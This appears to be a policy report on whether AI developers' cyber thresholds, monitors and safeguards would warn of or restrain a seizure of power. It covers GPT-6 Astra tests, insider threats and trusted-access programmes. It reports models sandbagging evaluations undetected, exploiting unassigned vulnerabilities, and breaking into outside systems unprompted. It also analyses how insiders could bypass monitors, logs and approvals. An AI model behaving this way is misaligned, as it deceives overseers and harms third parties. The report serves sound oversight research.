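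Before confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, so some staff were already using the model when the warning came. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, on 1 September, and released Astra two days after that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had stopped using two tests of High capability, its internal capture-the-flag tasks and the benchmark CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. The table gives the results that OpenAI or Irregular, an outside security company, reported for both Astra and Sol.

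| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Complete 226 attacks on real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out 10 multi-stage operations, average success | 59% | 27% |
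| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | Find and exploit vulnerabilities | 100% | 85% |
| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | Attack simulated networks | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | Evasion | 52% | 51% |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspects that this score is too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI then built a version with 20 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and also found two zero-days.

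SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in browser engines. Its public grading program could not reliably trace the cause of a crash, so even a perfect model would have lost marks. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the answers.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real products. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were told not to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra, working with up to 64 subordinate agents, took 29 hours to build an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

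The Critical threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes only these two trials in detail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, however, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. One of its successes was against a browser's JavaScript engine, after the testers had turned off the sandbox. Both companies could be right, because they may mean different things by "hardened". But another developer with the same scores could have decided that its model was still below Critical.

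Irregular's results also show how hard it is to predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. Astra solved 30 percent of the challenges Irregular had labelled Medium and 39 percent of those labelled Hard. A developer that bases its warning threshold on the hardest tasks could therefore miss a model that is already good at something useful to a plotter.

### A hardened network with nobody defending it

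AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the latest major range result. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a small and weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. Despite its name, it simulates the office network of a fictional company that produces commercial research, not an industrial system.

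GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12. Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results are better evidence of what a holder of the models could do than of what an ordinary subscriber could.

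Change this fast makes it harder to rely on tests for advance warning. OpenAI released all three models between July and November. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer, but the models beat it the first time AISI used it. When results go from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next, the test gives no sign beforehand that the capability is close. Testers could get earlier warning by recording how far the failing models get.

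KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the range has no security team, cloud systems or real users, and is smaller than most corporate networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI cautions that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British corporate networks, but expects defenders could usually detect such attacks.

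Lasting control requires keeping access undetected, and the best available evidence on how well models can do this is Irregular's evasion score. Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent, even though Astra was far better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model can apparently reach the highest cyber threshold without becoming much better at staying hidden.

A takeover might also require attacks on many targets to succeed together. Suppose a plotter needs to control 20 systems at the same hour, and the model has an independent 90 percent chance of success against each. The chance of getting all 20 is only about 12 percent, while a criminal who needs only one of them is almost certain to succeed. Some tests count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once, which fits the criminal's case far better than the plotter's.

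The cost of attacking is unlikely to protect the 20 systems. At $168 each, a thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, a trivial sum for a developer or a government. The plotter could also break in early and try again after each failure, although every failure gives defenders a chance to notice. A test of this ability would need several networks, a deadline and defenders who can warn one another.

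### Power and water systems

OpenAI's catastrophic misuse scenarios for Astra include the disruption of industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and small groups. But the tests it describes involve browsers, operating systems, phones, databases and other general-purpose technology, and none is set in a power station or a water plant.

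Frenos, a cybersecurity company, published a study in October 2026 that partly fills this gap. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave 10 models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach specific objectives. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan. The best three models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts.

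The other models did much worse. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 36.2 percent. General capability may therefore be a poor guide to skill at planning industrial attacks. Alternatively, some models may have refused to help, in which case their scores would understate what they could do for someone who had removed the refusals. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot compare these results with the models' scores on other cyber tests.

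Frenos sells security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. More importantly, it tested planning, not execution. A plan can look complete and still fail because a pump responds more slowly than expected or an operator notices an odd reading. But Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have improved the models' performance.

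A full test would connect planning to physical results. The laboratory experiment that Townsend reported, in which agents moved unfamiliar equipment, covers some of the physical side. Testing on a working plant is risky because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt service. Simulating attacks may become easier, however. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes a tool from a US national laboratory that uses Claude to reproduce complex attacks quickly so that defenders can develop protections.

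### Six flagged models out of ten

Even a perfectly accurate hacking test would not identify which models could lead to a seizure of control, because that also depends on who holds them. Suppose, for illustration, that testers examine ten models and six cross the cyber threshold. Only two of the ten belong to people whose access and allies would let them use the model to seize control, and both are among the six. The test would narrow the search from ten models to six, but it would not identify which two of the six could lead to a seizure.

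| | Crosses the threshold | Does not cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder could use it for a seizure | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Holder could not | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The flag catches both dangerous models, as the detection premise requires, but it is a rather weak signal. Without test results, a model picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A flag raises that chance to 33 percent, since only two of the six flagged models are dangerous. The absence of a flag is more useful, because it lowers the chance to zero.

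A year later, all ten models cross the threshold. The two dangerous models are still flagged, but so are the other eight, and a flagged model again has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Each flag can still trigger safeguards, so the threshold may still have some value as a restraint. As a warning, it no longer helps a regulator decide which company to investigate first.

Real models may be following the same pattern. KBY Technologies reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. OpenAI could add a cyber threshold above Critical, but it would have to keep finding tests that the newest models fail.

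Different hacking skills may spread at different speeds. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but could not run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable comparison models did so in an average of 20 tasks. A threshold based on browser exploits would probably not flag Kimi K3, while one based on moving through a weakly defended network might. The second skill would matter more to an attacker who already has a way into a ministry.

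Defenders also get better models as these capabilities spread. A threshold measures how capable a model is, but not how far ahead it is of the defenders' models, which may matter more in an attempt to seize control.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December, the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.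 They announced no pause, but said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A weakness of this kind could be very useful for seizing control. Someone who can forge a supplier's digital signature can make malicious software look like an official update. Someone who can decrypt intercepted traffic can read officials' messages without breaking into their computers and leaving traces there. Public information does not show whether the companies' findings would allow either.

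OpenAI's Critical threshold covers only part of this danger. If a model used a forged signature to break into hardened systems by itself, the attack would probably count as a new strategy carried out from start to finish. If the model only found the mathematical weakness and people built the attack, the model would meet neither of the threshold's conditions. Passively reading messages might not count either, because it involves no attack on a hardened target. Google's threshold suits these cases better, since any help with high-impact attacks can count if it adds enough expected harm.

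The tests have a similar gap in cryptography. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capture-the-flag tasks often include cryptographic puzzles, but these usually contain a deliberate mistake for the player to find. Solving them does not show that a model can break a scheme that specialists have studied for decades. OpenAI has also retired its own capture-the-flag tasks, and its current benchmarks concentrate on software.

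A model that can do such mathematics may be good enough at hacking to cross the threshold anyway. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical before the cryptography findings became public. But the government would not have learned from a flag for browser exploits that its encryption was at risk. It learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them, and anyone who meant to exploit one would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

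### Whether the warning comes in time

Many gaps in the tests make hacking look easier than it would be in a real takeover. A model that beats an undefended network might fail against a good security team, so a developer that acts on the easier result acts early. OpenAI seems to have done this with Astra. When OpenAI gave the warning, Astra was no better than its predecessor at evasion and had not beaten Irregular's hardest targets. An outsider or a lone engineer with Astra would probably still have been far from lasting control of a telephone network or a power grid.

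Other features of the tests make them harder than a holder's real task. OpenAI barred its experts from helping Astra, and AISI gave the models no passwords. A security service could supply expert help and passwords, so it might get what it needed from a model that OpenAI rated only High.

Recent intrusions show that a test of zero-day discovery can miss a model that is already able to get into systems. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. These cases involve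 access to systems, not seizure of control over states or infrastructure.

Outside testers may not provide the first warning either. AISI published its Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra almost three months after OpenAI released the model. Earlier in the year, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests had taken action against real people, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response. By the start of October, AISI was ready to resume most testing with tighter limits on internet access. Those limits protect the public but make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have the internet.

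The most serious difficulty is that the developer controls the early tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in experiments where researchers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted in ordinary use. But a chief executive who wanted to hide a model's abilities could tell it to do badly, or simply delay the test or provide poor tools. Independent testing would help only if the testers received the version of the model that the executive was using.

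The premise that cyber tests would flag the capability in time is therefore fairly convincing when the developer tests honestly and the potential attacker has few resources besides the model. It is much less convincing for a government client that needs less hacking ability because of the access it already has. When the threat is the developer's own leadership, the premise depends on the honesty of the people the tests are supposed to expose.

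## Whether the required safeguards restrain the developer

A developer that tests its model honestly and finds that it has crossed a cyber threshold must put safeguards in place. These restrain someone who holds the model only if that person cannot bypass or disable them. Developers designed most of these safeguards to control customers and thieves, but an engineer or chief executive at the company works behind these safeguards and may help run them.

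### Who controls each safeguard

The table describes the likely arrangement at a typical developer. "Leadership" means the chief executive and the few people who share the authority to direct the company.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | Who can switch it off | Who outside would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Researchers who train the model | Leadership, or staff with permission to use a version that does not refuse | Probably nobody, unless outside testers can examine the internal version |
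| Usage monitoring | Safety and security staff, with automated monitors | Leadership, or anyone who can exempt a task | Perhaps the owner of a system that the model attacks |
| Access limits | Security staff, and managers who approve requests | Leadership, by granting access | Probably nobody |
| Protection of weights | Security staff | Leadership, by authorising a copy | Perhaps a security auditor |
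| Halt to development | Leadership | Leadership, unless the board overrules it | Perhaps a cloud supplier that sees the computers still at work |

Refusals offer little protection inside a company, partly because testing a model's hacking ability requires a version without them. OpenAI runs these tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, so that the results reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This is sensible, but it means the company has already built the version that an insider planning to seize control would most want by the time it knows the model is dangerous.

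An engineer acting alone would still find that version hard to exploit. For models that reach High, OpenAI limits staff to the access their jobs require, logs that access, and wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. The engineer might manage a few hours of unauthorised use, but running thousands of agents for weeks would tie up computers that colleagues are waiting to use. An engineer who copied the weights to escape this scrutiny would need another data centre to run them. A halt to development would probably also restrain a lone engineer, since one person could hardly restart a large training run in secret.

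Employees who maintain the controls are harder to restrain. An administrator of the monitoring system might exempt their own work from it, and someone who manages access could approve a false request. Giving these jobs to different people reduces the risk, and OpenAI's security rules include that principle.

A chief executive can get past most of these obstacles by asking staff for help. Staff have little reason to suspect a crime when the request comes from the head of the company, especially if the executive describes the work as a confidential test for a client. If the developer already attacks browsers and operating systems to measure its models, one more attack is easy to explain. The executive can also set up a small team in which each person knows only part of the project.

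### Rules for use inside the company

When a model crosses the cyber threshold, Google requires misuse safeguards such as refusals and usage monitoring "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google also schedules its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a model's first external deployment, so a model it never released might not receive one, although Google says it monitors capabilities throughout a model's life.

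Google relies on baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions to guard against insiders. It does not explain in its framework why these are enough or which insiders it had in mind. A background check may reveal an applicant's criminal record, but it is a poor guide to what a trusted executive will do ten years later.

Google takes internal use more seriously when the danger comes from the model itself. It assesses "high-risk" internal deployments of models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, it also recommends stronger security, which may include preventing any one person from accessing the weights on their own. This would be one of the more useful protections against misuse by an executive, but Google recommends a lower level of security for models that cross only the cyber threshold.

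OpenAI leaves a similar gap at its High threshold. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, while large-scale internal use requires safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI's stricter standard at Critical requires its approach to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", which on an ordinary reading covers a chief executive as well as an engineer. Neither Google nor Anthropic makes such a commitment in a rule about hacking.

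OpenAI's framework does not specify what protection a Critical model would need. It says OpenAI will halt development of such a model until it has worked out a suitable standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document isn't much of a commitment, because its passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. That omission matters a great deal for insider threats, because a company could call its controls robust if they stop most careless engineers, or only if they stop a chief executive who has planned for a year.

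Anthropic describes protection against insiders in the most detail, though only for AI that can automate research. It recommends controls on everyone up to the chief executive, including a usage policy for a developer's own staff. It also recommends that developers account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for unauthorized changes to a model. These measures would be a serious obstacle to an executive, but they are only a recommendation to the industry.

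Anthropic's plan for itself is less ambitious. At the same threshold, it intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. It would publish noteworthy findings, and at least one disinterested outsider would review them. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks come from misalignment or automated research.

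These versions all appear to have been current in early December 2026. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December and still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

### Who makes the final decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to deploy a model and how much risk to accept. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive could approve a weaker version of a rule they found inconvenient.

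OpenAI's board can reverse these decisions, and one of its committees can demand reports, but directors must first know there is something to ask about. An executive with a secret project would not submit it for review. That would breach the framework and give the board good grounds to dismiss the executive, but the board could act only if it found out in time.

A board that dismisses a popular chief executive may not be able to keep him out. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. That dispute was not about a seizure of control, and employees would probably side with directors who had evidence of a serious crime.

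Anthropic spreads authority a little more widely. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together approve the company's risk reports and development plans. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The board must also approve changes to the policy.

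Anthropic also gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, so a danger described in them would be hard to conceal. But a plot would not appear in the reports. A chief executive who bypassed the process would face much the same obstacles as one at OpenAI. Google states only that the "appropriate governance function" decides, so outsiders cannot tell who could overrule whom.

### What OpenAI did inside the company

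OpenAI's response to Astra is the best evidence of how a cyber threshold can restrain a developer. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also started to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI described the monitoring on 18 August. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the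 alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the threshold was not the only cause. Even so, OpenAI gave up time and computing power it could have used to compete with other developers.

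Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is less clear. The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused the Astra work that failed its new security requirements and continued the work that met them. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new requirements were the missing standard for safeguards. But it wrote those requirements, judged whether its work met them and decided when to restart, and the framework did not require any outsider to agree.

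The monitoring might still hinder a malicious leader, because it examines what the model does regardless of who instructed it. If an executive told Astra to break into a ministry, the detectors should alert three teams. The executive would need a convincing excuse or a way to run the model outside the monitored systems. Much would depend on how "unauthorised" is interpreted, since the executive has the power to authorise activity.

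OpenAI does not seem to have designed its internal measures to stop a plot by its own leadership. When it confirmed the Critical rating, it singled out misaligned actions by the model as a danger during internal development as well as after release. In November, it again placed protection against misuse at the release stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI now trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures would help against a runaway model or a rogue engineer, but in a plot by the leadership, someone would have to give the order against the wishes of the people in charge.

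### Attacks that started inside OpenAI

Even an unreleased model running on the developer's own computers can affect other people's computers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed the models to target that company.

OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

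The delay was longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June but the government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

The two breaches are more useful as evidence about the timing of warnings than as examples of a leader defeating safeguards, since no executive ordered either one. A coup can succeed or fail overnight, so a warning a week later would be useless. A late warning would be more useful against someone trying to keep control of a telephone network for months. But a leadership trying to hide an attack would presumably take longer to disclose it than one that had merely failed to notice it.

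### Whether colleagues would stop a leader

Developers can argue that their controls involve more people than a chief executive could corrupt. Taking over a telephone network with a model would require engineers to set up the agents, security staff to ignore the alarms and managers to overlook the computing costs. Any of them might refuse, resign or call a journalist. Logs would make such resistance more likely, because anyone who cooperated would know that investigators could later trace their actions. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework and, with some limits, request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

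This argument is good for an ambitious plot at a large company today, but weaker for a small operation, such as reading the messages of a few politicians during a disputed election. That might require only two or three trusted engineers, and the rest of the staff could not object because they would not know about it.

The more basic objection is that the leadership controls the people and systems meant to restrain it. The head of security may be honest, but the chief executive can replace them. Logs are useful only if someone reads them and can act on what they find. A director can ask hard questions, but will usually get the answers from the executives. Most leaders are not plotting anything and will want the controls to work, so the controls are not a sham. But they are reliable only if the leader acts in good faith, and a leader who was plotting would not.

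Colleagues will also become a weaker check as agents take over their work, including reviewing alarms. The models most useful for a seizure may therefore arrive around the time staff are least able to prevent one.

A safeguard that a leader can override may still be worth having if the leader cannot do so secretly. An executive who has to order three teams to ignore an alarm gives all three a reason to be suspicious. The value of each proposed safeguard therefore depends partly on who would learn that the leadership had switched it off, and whether the leadership also controls that person.

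### Approvals and logs

Multi-person approval would prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from using a model's full hacking ability alone. How well it works depends on who chooses the approvers. Suppose 40 employees can approve such requests and two of them would go along with a plot. If a computer picks two approvers at random, the chance that it picks both accomplices is 1 in 780. If the chief executive picks them, he or she can choose the accomplices and the request will pass. An executive could keep submitting requests until the right pair came up, but with every refusal more people would know about the attempt.

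The rule also has to cover its own removal, because an executive who can cancel the approval system with one instruction doesn't need accomplices among the approvers. A company could require the board's consent to any change and have the system notify directors automatically. This would slow urgent work, so the company might reserve it for versions of the model without refusals and for operations against systems it does not own.

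Control of logs raises a similar problem. OpenAI suggests recording agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit, as a possible safeguard against misaligned models. The same record could show who gave the agents their instructions. But if only the company can read it, a leader can tell the security team not to check it.

Giving outsiders a complete copy of the logs would let them detect tampering, but it would also expose trade secrets and perhaps details of unpatched flaws. A compromise would be to send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code calculated from its contents. If the company later altered an entry, the codes would no longer match, so the outside body could verify the logs during an investigation without reading them every day. This would not reveal an attack while it was happening, and it would fail if the leadership ran the model on computers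 that kept no logs.

### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers are harder for a leader to dismiss than employees, and several now work inside OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes, speaking to employees and publishing results. An assessor who can talk to staff privately might well hear about a strange project that formal reports left out.

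But OpenAI invited these assessors, and their main job is to study models. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to address limitations in the data they had received. This was cooperative, but a company with something to hide could have declined to invite them back after the first visit. To detect a plot, assessors would need a right of access that the leadership could not withdraw, and permission to ask who had been using the models and why.

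Anthropic has stricter rules on who may review its risk reports. A reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, though the Trust can request a review at other times. A separate reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A leader who misused a model in a way those procedures do not cover could still satisfy that reviewer.

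Another OpenAI proposal could be the basis for a broader review. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The eventual goal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI's early guidelines focus on technical safeguards, operating practices and incidents of misalignment. If a safety case also had to show that no executive could misuse the model, reviewers would have a specific claim to challenge.

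### Whistleblowers

An employee who discovers a plot needs somewhere to report it. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of violations and promises to protect the people who make them. It also promises that at least one board member will receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The framework makes no such promise for reports about the chief executive, which most need to reach a board member.

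California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the law's rules for developers. A bloodless seizure would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so an employee reporting one might have to rely on a violation of those rules.

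That makes the wording of the frameworks more important, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own. An OpenAI employee could point to the company's commitment that safeguards for Critical models must withstand malicious insiders. A Google employee would have a harder time, because Google's framework does not require misuse safeguards for internal use. California's general whistleblower law may help both, because it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking more broadly.

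Whistleblower law does not help people who don't know what they are working on. An engineer asked to test a model against a copy of a ministry's network may not know that the executive plans to attack the real one. The law therefore works best combined with approvals and logs, which give more people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Forethought's proposals for developers

Several recommendations in Forethought's 2025 report on coups apply directly to a developer's leadership. One is that developers should make their information security strong enough to stop senior executives from accessing models without guardrails. This is similar to Anthropic's recommendation on insiders, but Forethought does not make it conditional on automated research, so hacking ability could also trigger it. OpenAI's Critical threshold still lacks a standard for internal malicious actors, and OpenAI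 could adopt this one.

Forethought also recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, whoever is asking. That would cover planning and persuasion as well as hacking. But this training protects against the leadership only if the versions the leadership uses also refuse. Developers would still need some versions without refusals for testing, so they would have to keep these under the strictest approval rules and delete them after the tests. A plotter could also divide the work into requests that each look harmless.

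Another proposal is for the developer to share more information about what its models can do and how it uses its computing power. An attack that relies on thousands of agents needs a lot of computing power, so an independent monitor could ask about a large unexplained project. But a small attack would use so little computing power that it would be easy to hide among the developer's ordinary work.

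Forethought's most far-reaching idea is that developers should share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. Defenders would then have an equally capable model even if every control inside the company had failed. However, each additional group with full access could also misuse it. Sharing would be safer if developers limited most of these groups to defensive work on their own systems, and it would have to begin when the company's leadership gained access.

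## Whether the required safeguards restrain a client

A client is easier to restrain than a developer's own leadership because the developer can supervise the client from outside. It can reject the client's application, monitor how the client uses the model and cut off access. But trusted access, the main arrangement for clients who want strong hacking ability, loosens some of the safeguards that a cyber threshold triggers. The remaining protection depends heavily on whether the developer chose its clients well.

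### How a client gets trusted access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove their identity, then describe their security work and choose one of three tiers. Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply a legal name, address and registration number. For the higher two tiers, an organisation must attest that it has protections such as background checks and company-controlled devices, and must usually offer evidence of its testers' skill. Anthropic aims to decide on lowest-tier applications within two days and middle-tier ones within two weeks.

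Approved clients accept special terms that limit them mainly to work on their own systems, and they need separate approval to work for customers. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. An administrator then turns on access for chosen staff, and the model refuses fewer of their requests. Anthropic normally retains data on what they do to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it finds any.

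OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, follows a similar sequence. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cyber security more widely. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee access. Clients may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Notable limits |
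|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Checking reported flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents | Individuals, companies and governments | Does not by itself reduce Astra's refusals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and controlled vulnerability research | Approved businesses and enterprises | The strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Similar to Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | No default limit on users |
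| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |

### Who received access first

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it planned to open the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue clients. It did not name the testers, so it is unclear whether the US government was among them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes Daybreak as providing unreleased models to governments as well as private organisations.

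The current terms are stricter than that plan suggested. A Daybreak Blue client gets fewer refusals from Astra only if its organisation also has approval for Daybreak Red. Governments have their own application form, but OpenAI describes Daybreak Red as available only to businesses and enterprises, so it is unclear how an agency would qualify.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists some clients, such as Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, as partners that keep access to the models themselves and use them to do security work for their customers. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work, so it does not promise all five in every case.

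Anthropic was much more selective at first. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and communications. Anthropic's framework no longer contained a cyber threshold by then, so it seems to have restricted Mythos by choice.

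None of the launch partners was a government agency, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic briefed senior US officials before any outsider could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it around mid-April. Some of the private partners had already been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. The US government was therefore an early client, though apparently not one of the first outside testers.

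### Whether vetting can show that a client is trustworthy

Trusted access assumes that the clients a developer admits will not misuse the model. Vetting is fairly good evidence of this when the client is a penetration-testing firm. Such a firm can show accreditations and past work, and if it attacked someone without permission, it would lose its business and its staff might go to prison.

The work clients have done so far is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. They were clearly doing the defensive work Anthropic wanted, but a count of flaws does not show whether anyone also used the model for something else. Neither company's description of its programme includes figures on how often approved clients break the terms.

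An infrastructure operator poses a different problem because its leaders may want to misuse the same system it is allowed to test. A telephone company may look for weaknesses in its own network, including in the controls that stop its executives from listening to calls. The rule against testing other people's systems would not prevent this. The company's leaders might not need the model, since they already have authorised access to much of the network. The rule gives more protection if they want to move from the telephone network into a ministry's network, which would be outside the permitted scope and might alert the developer.

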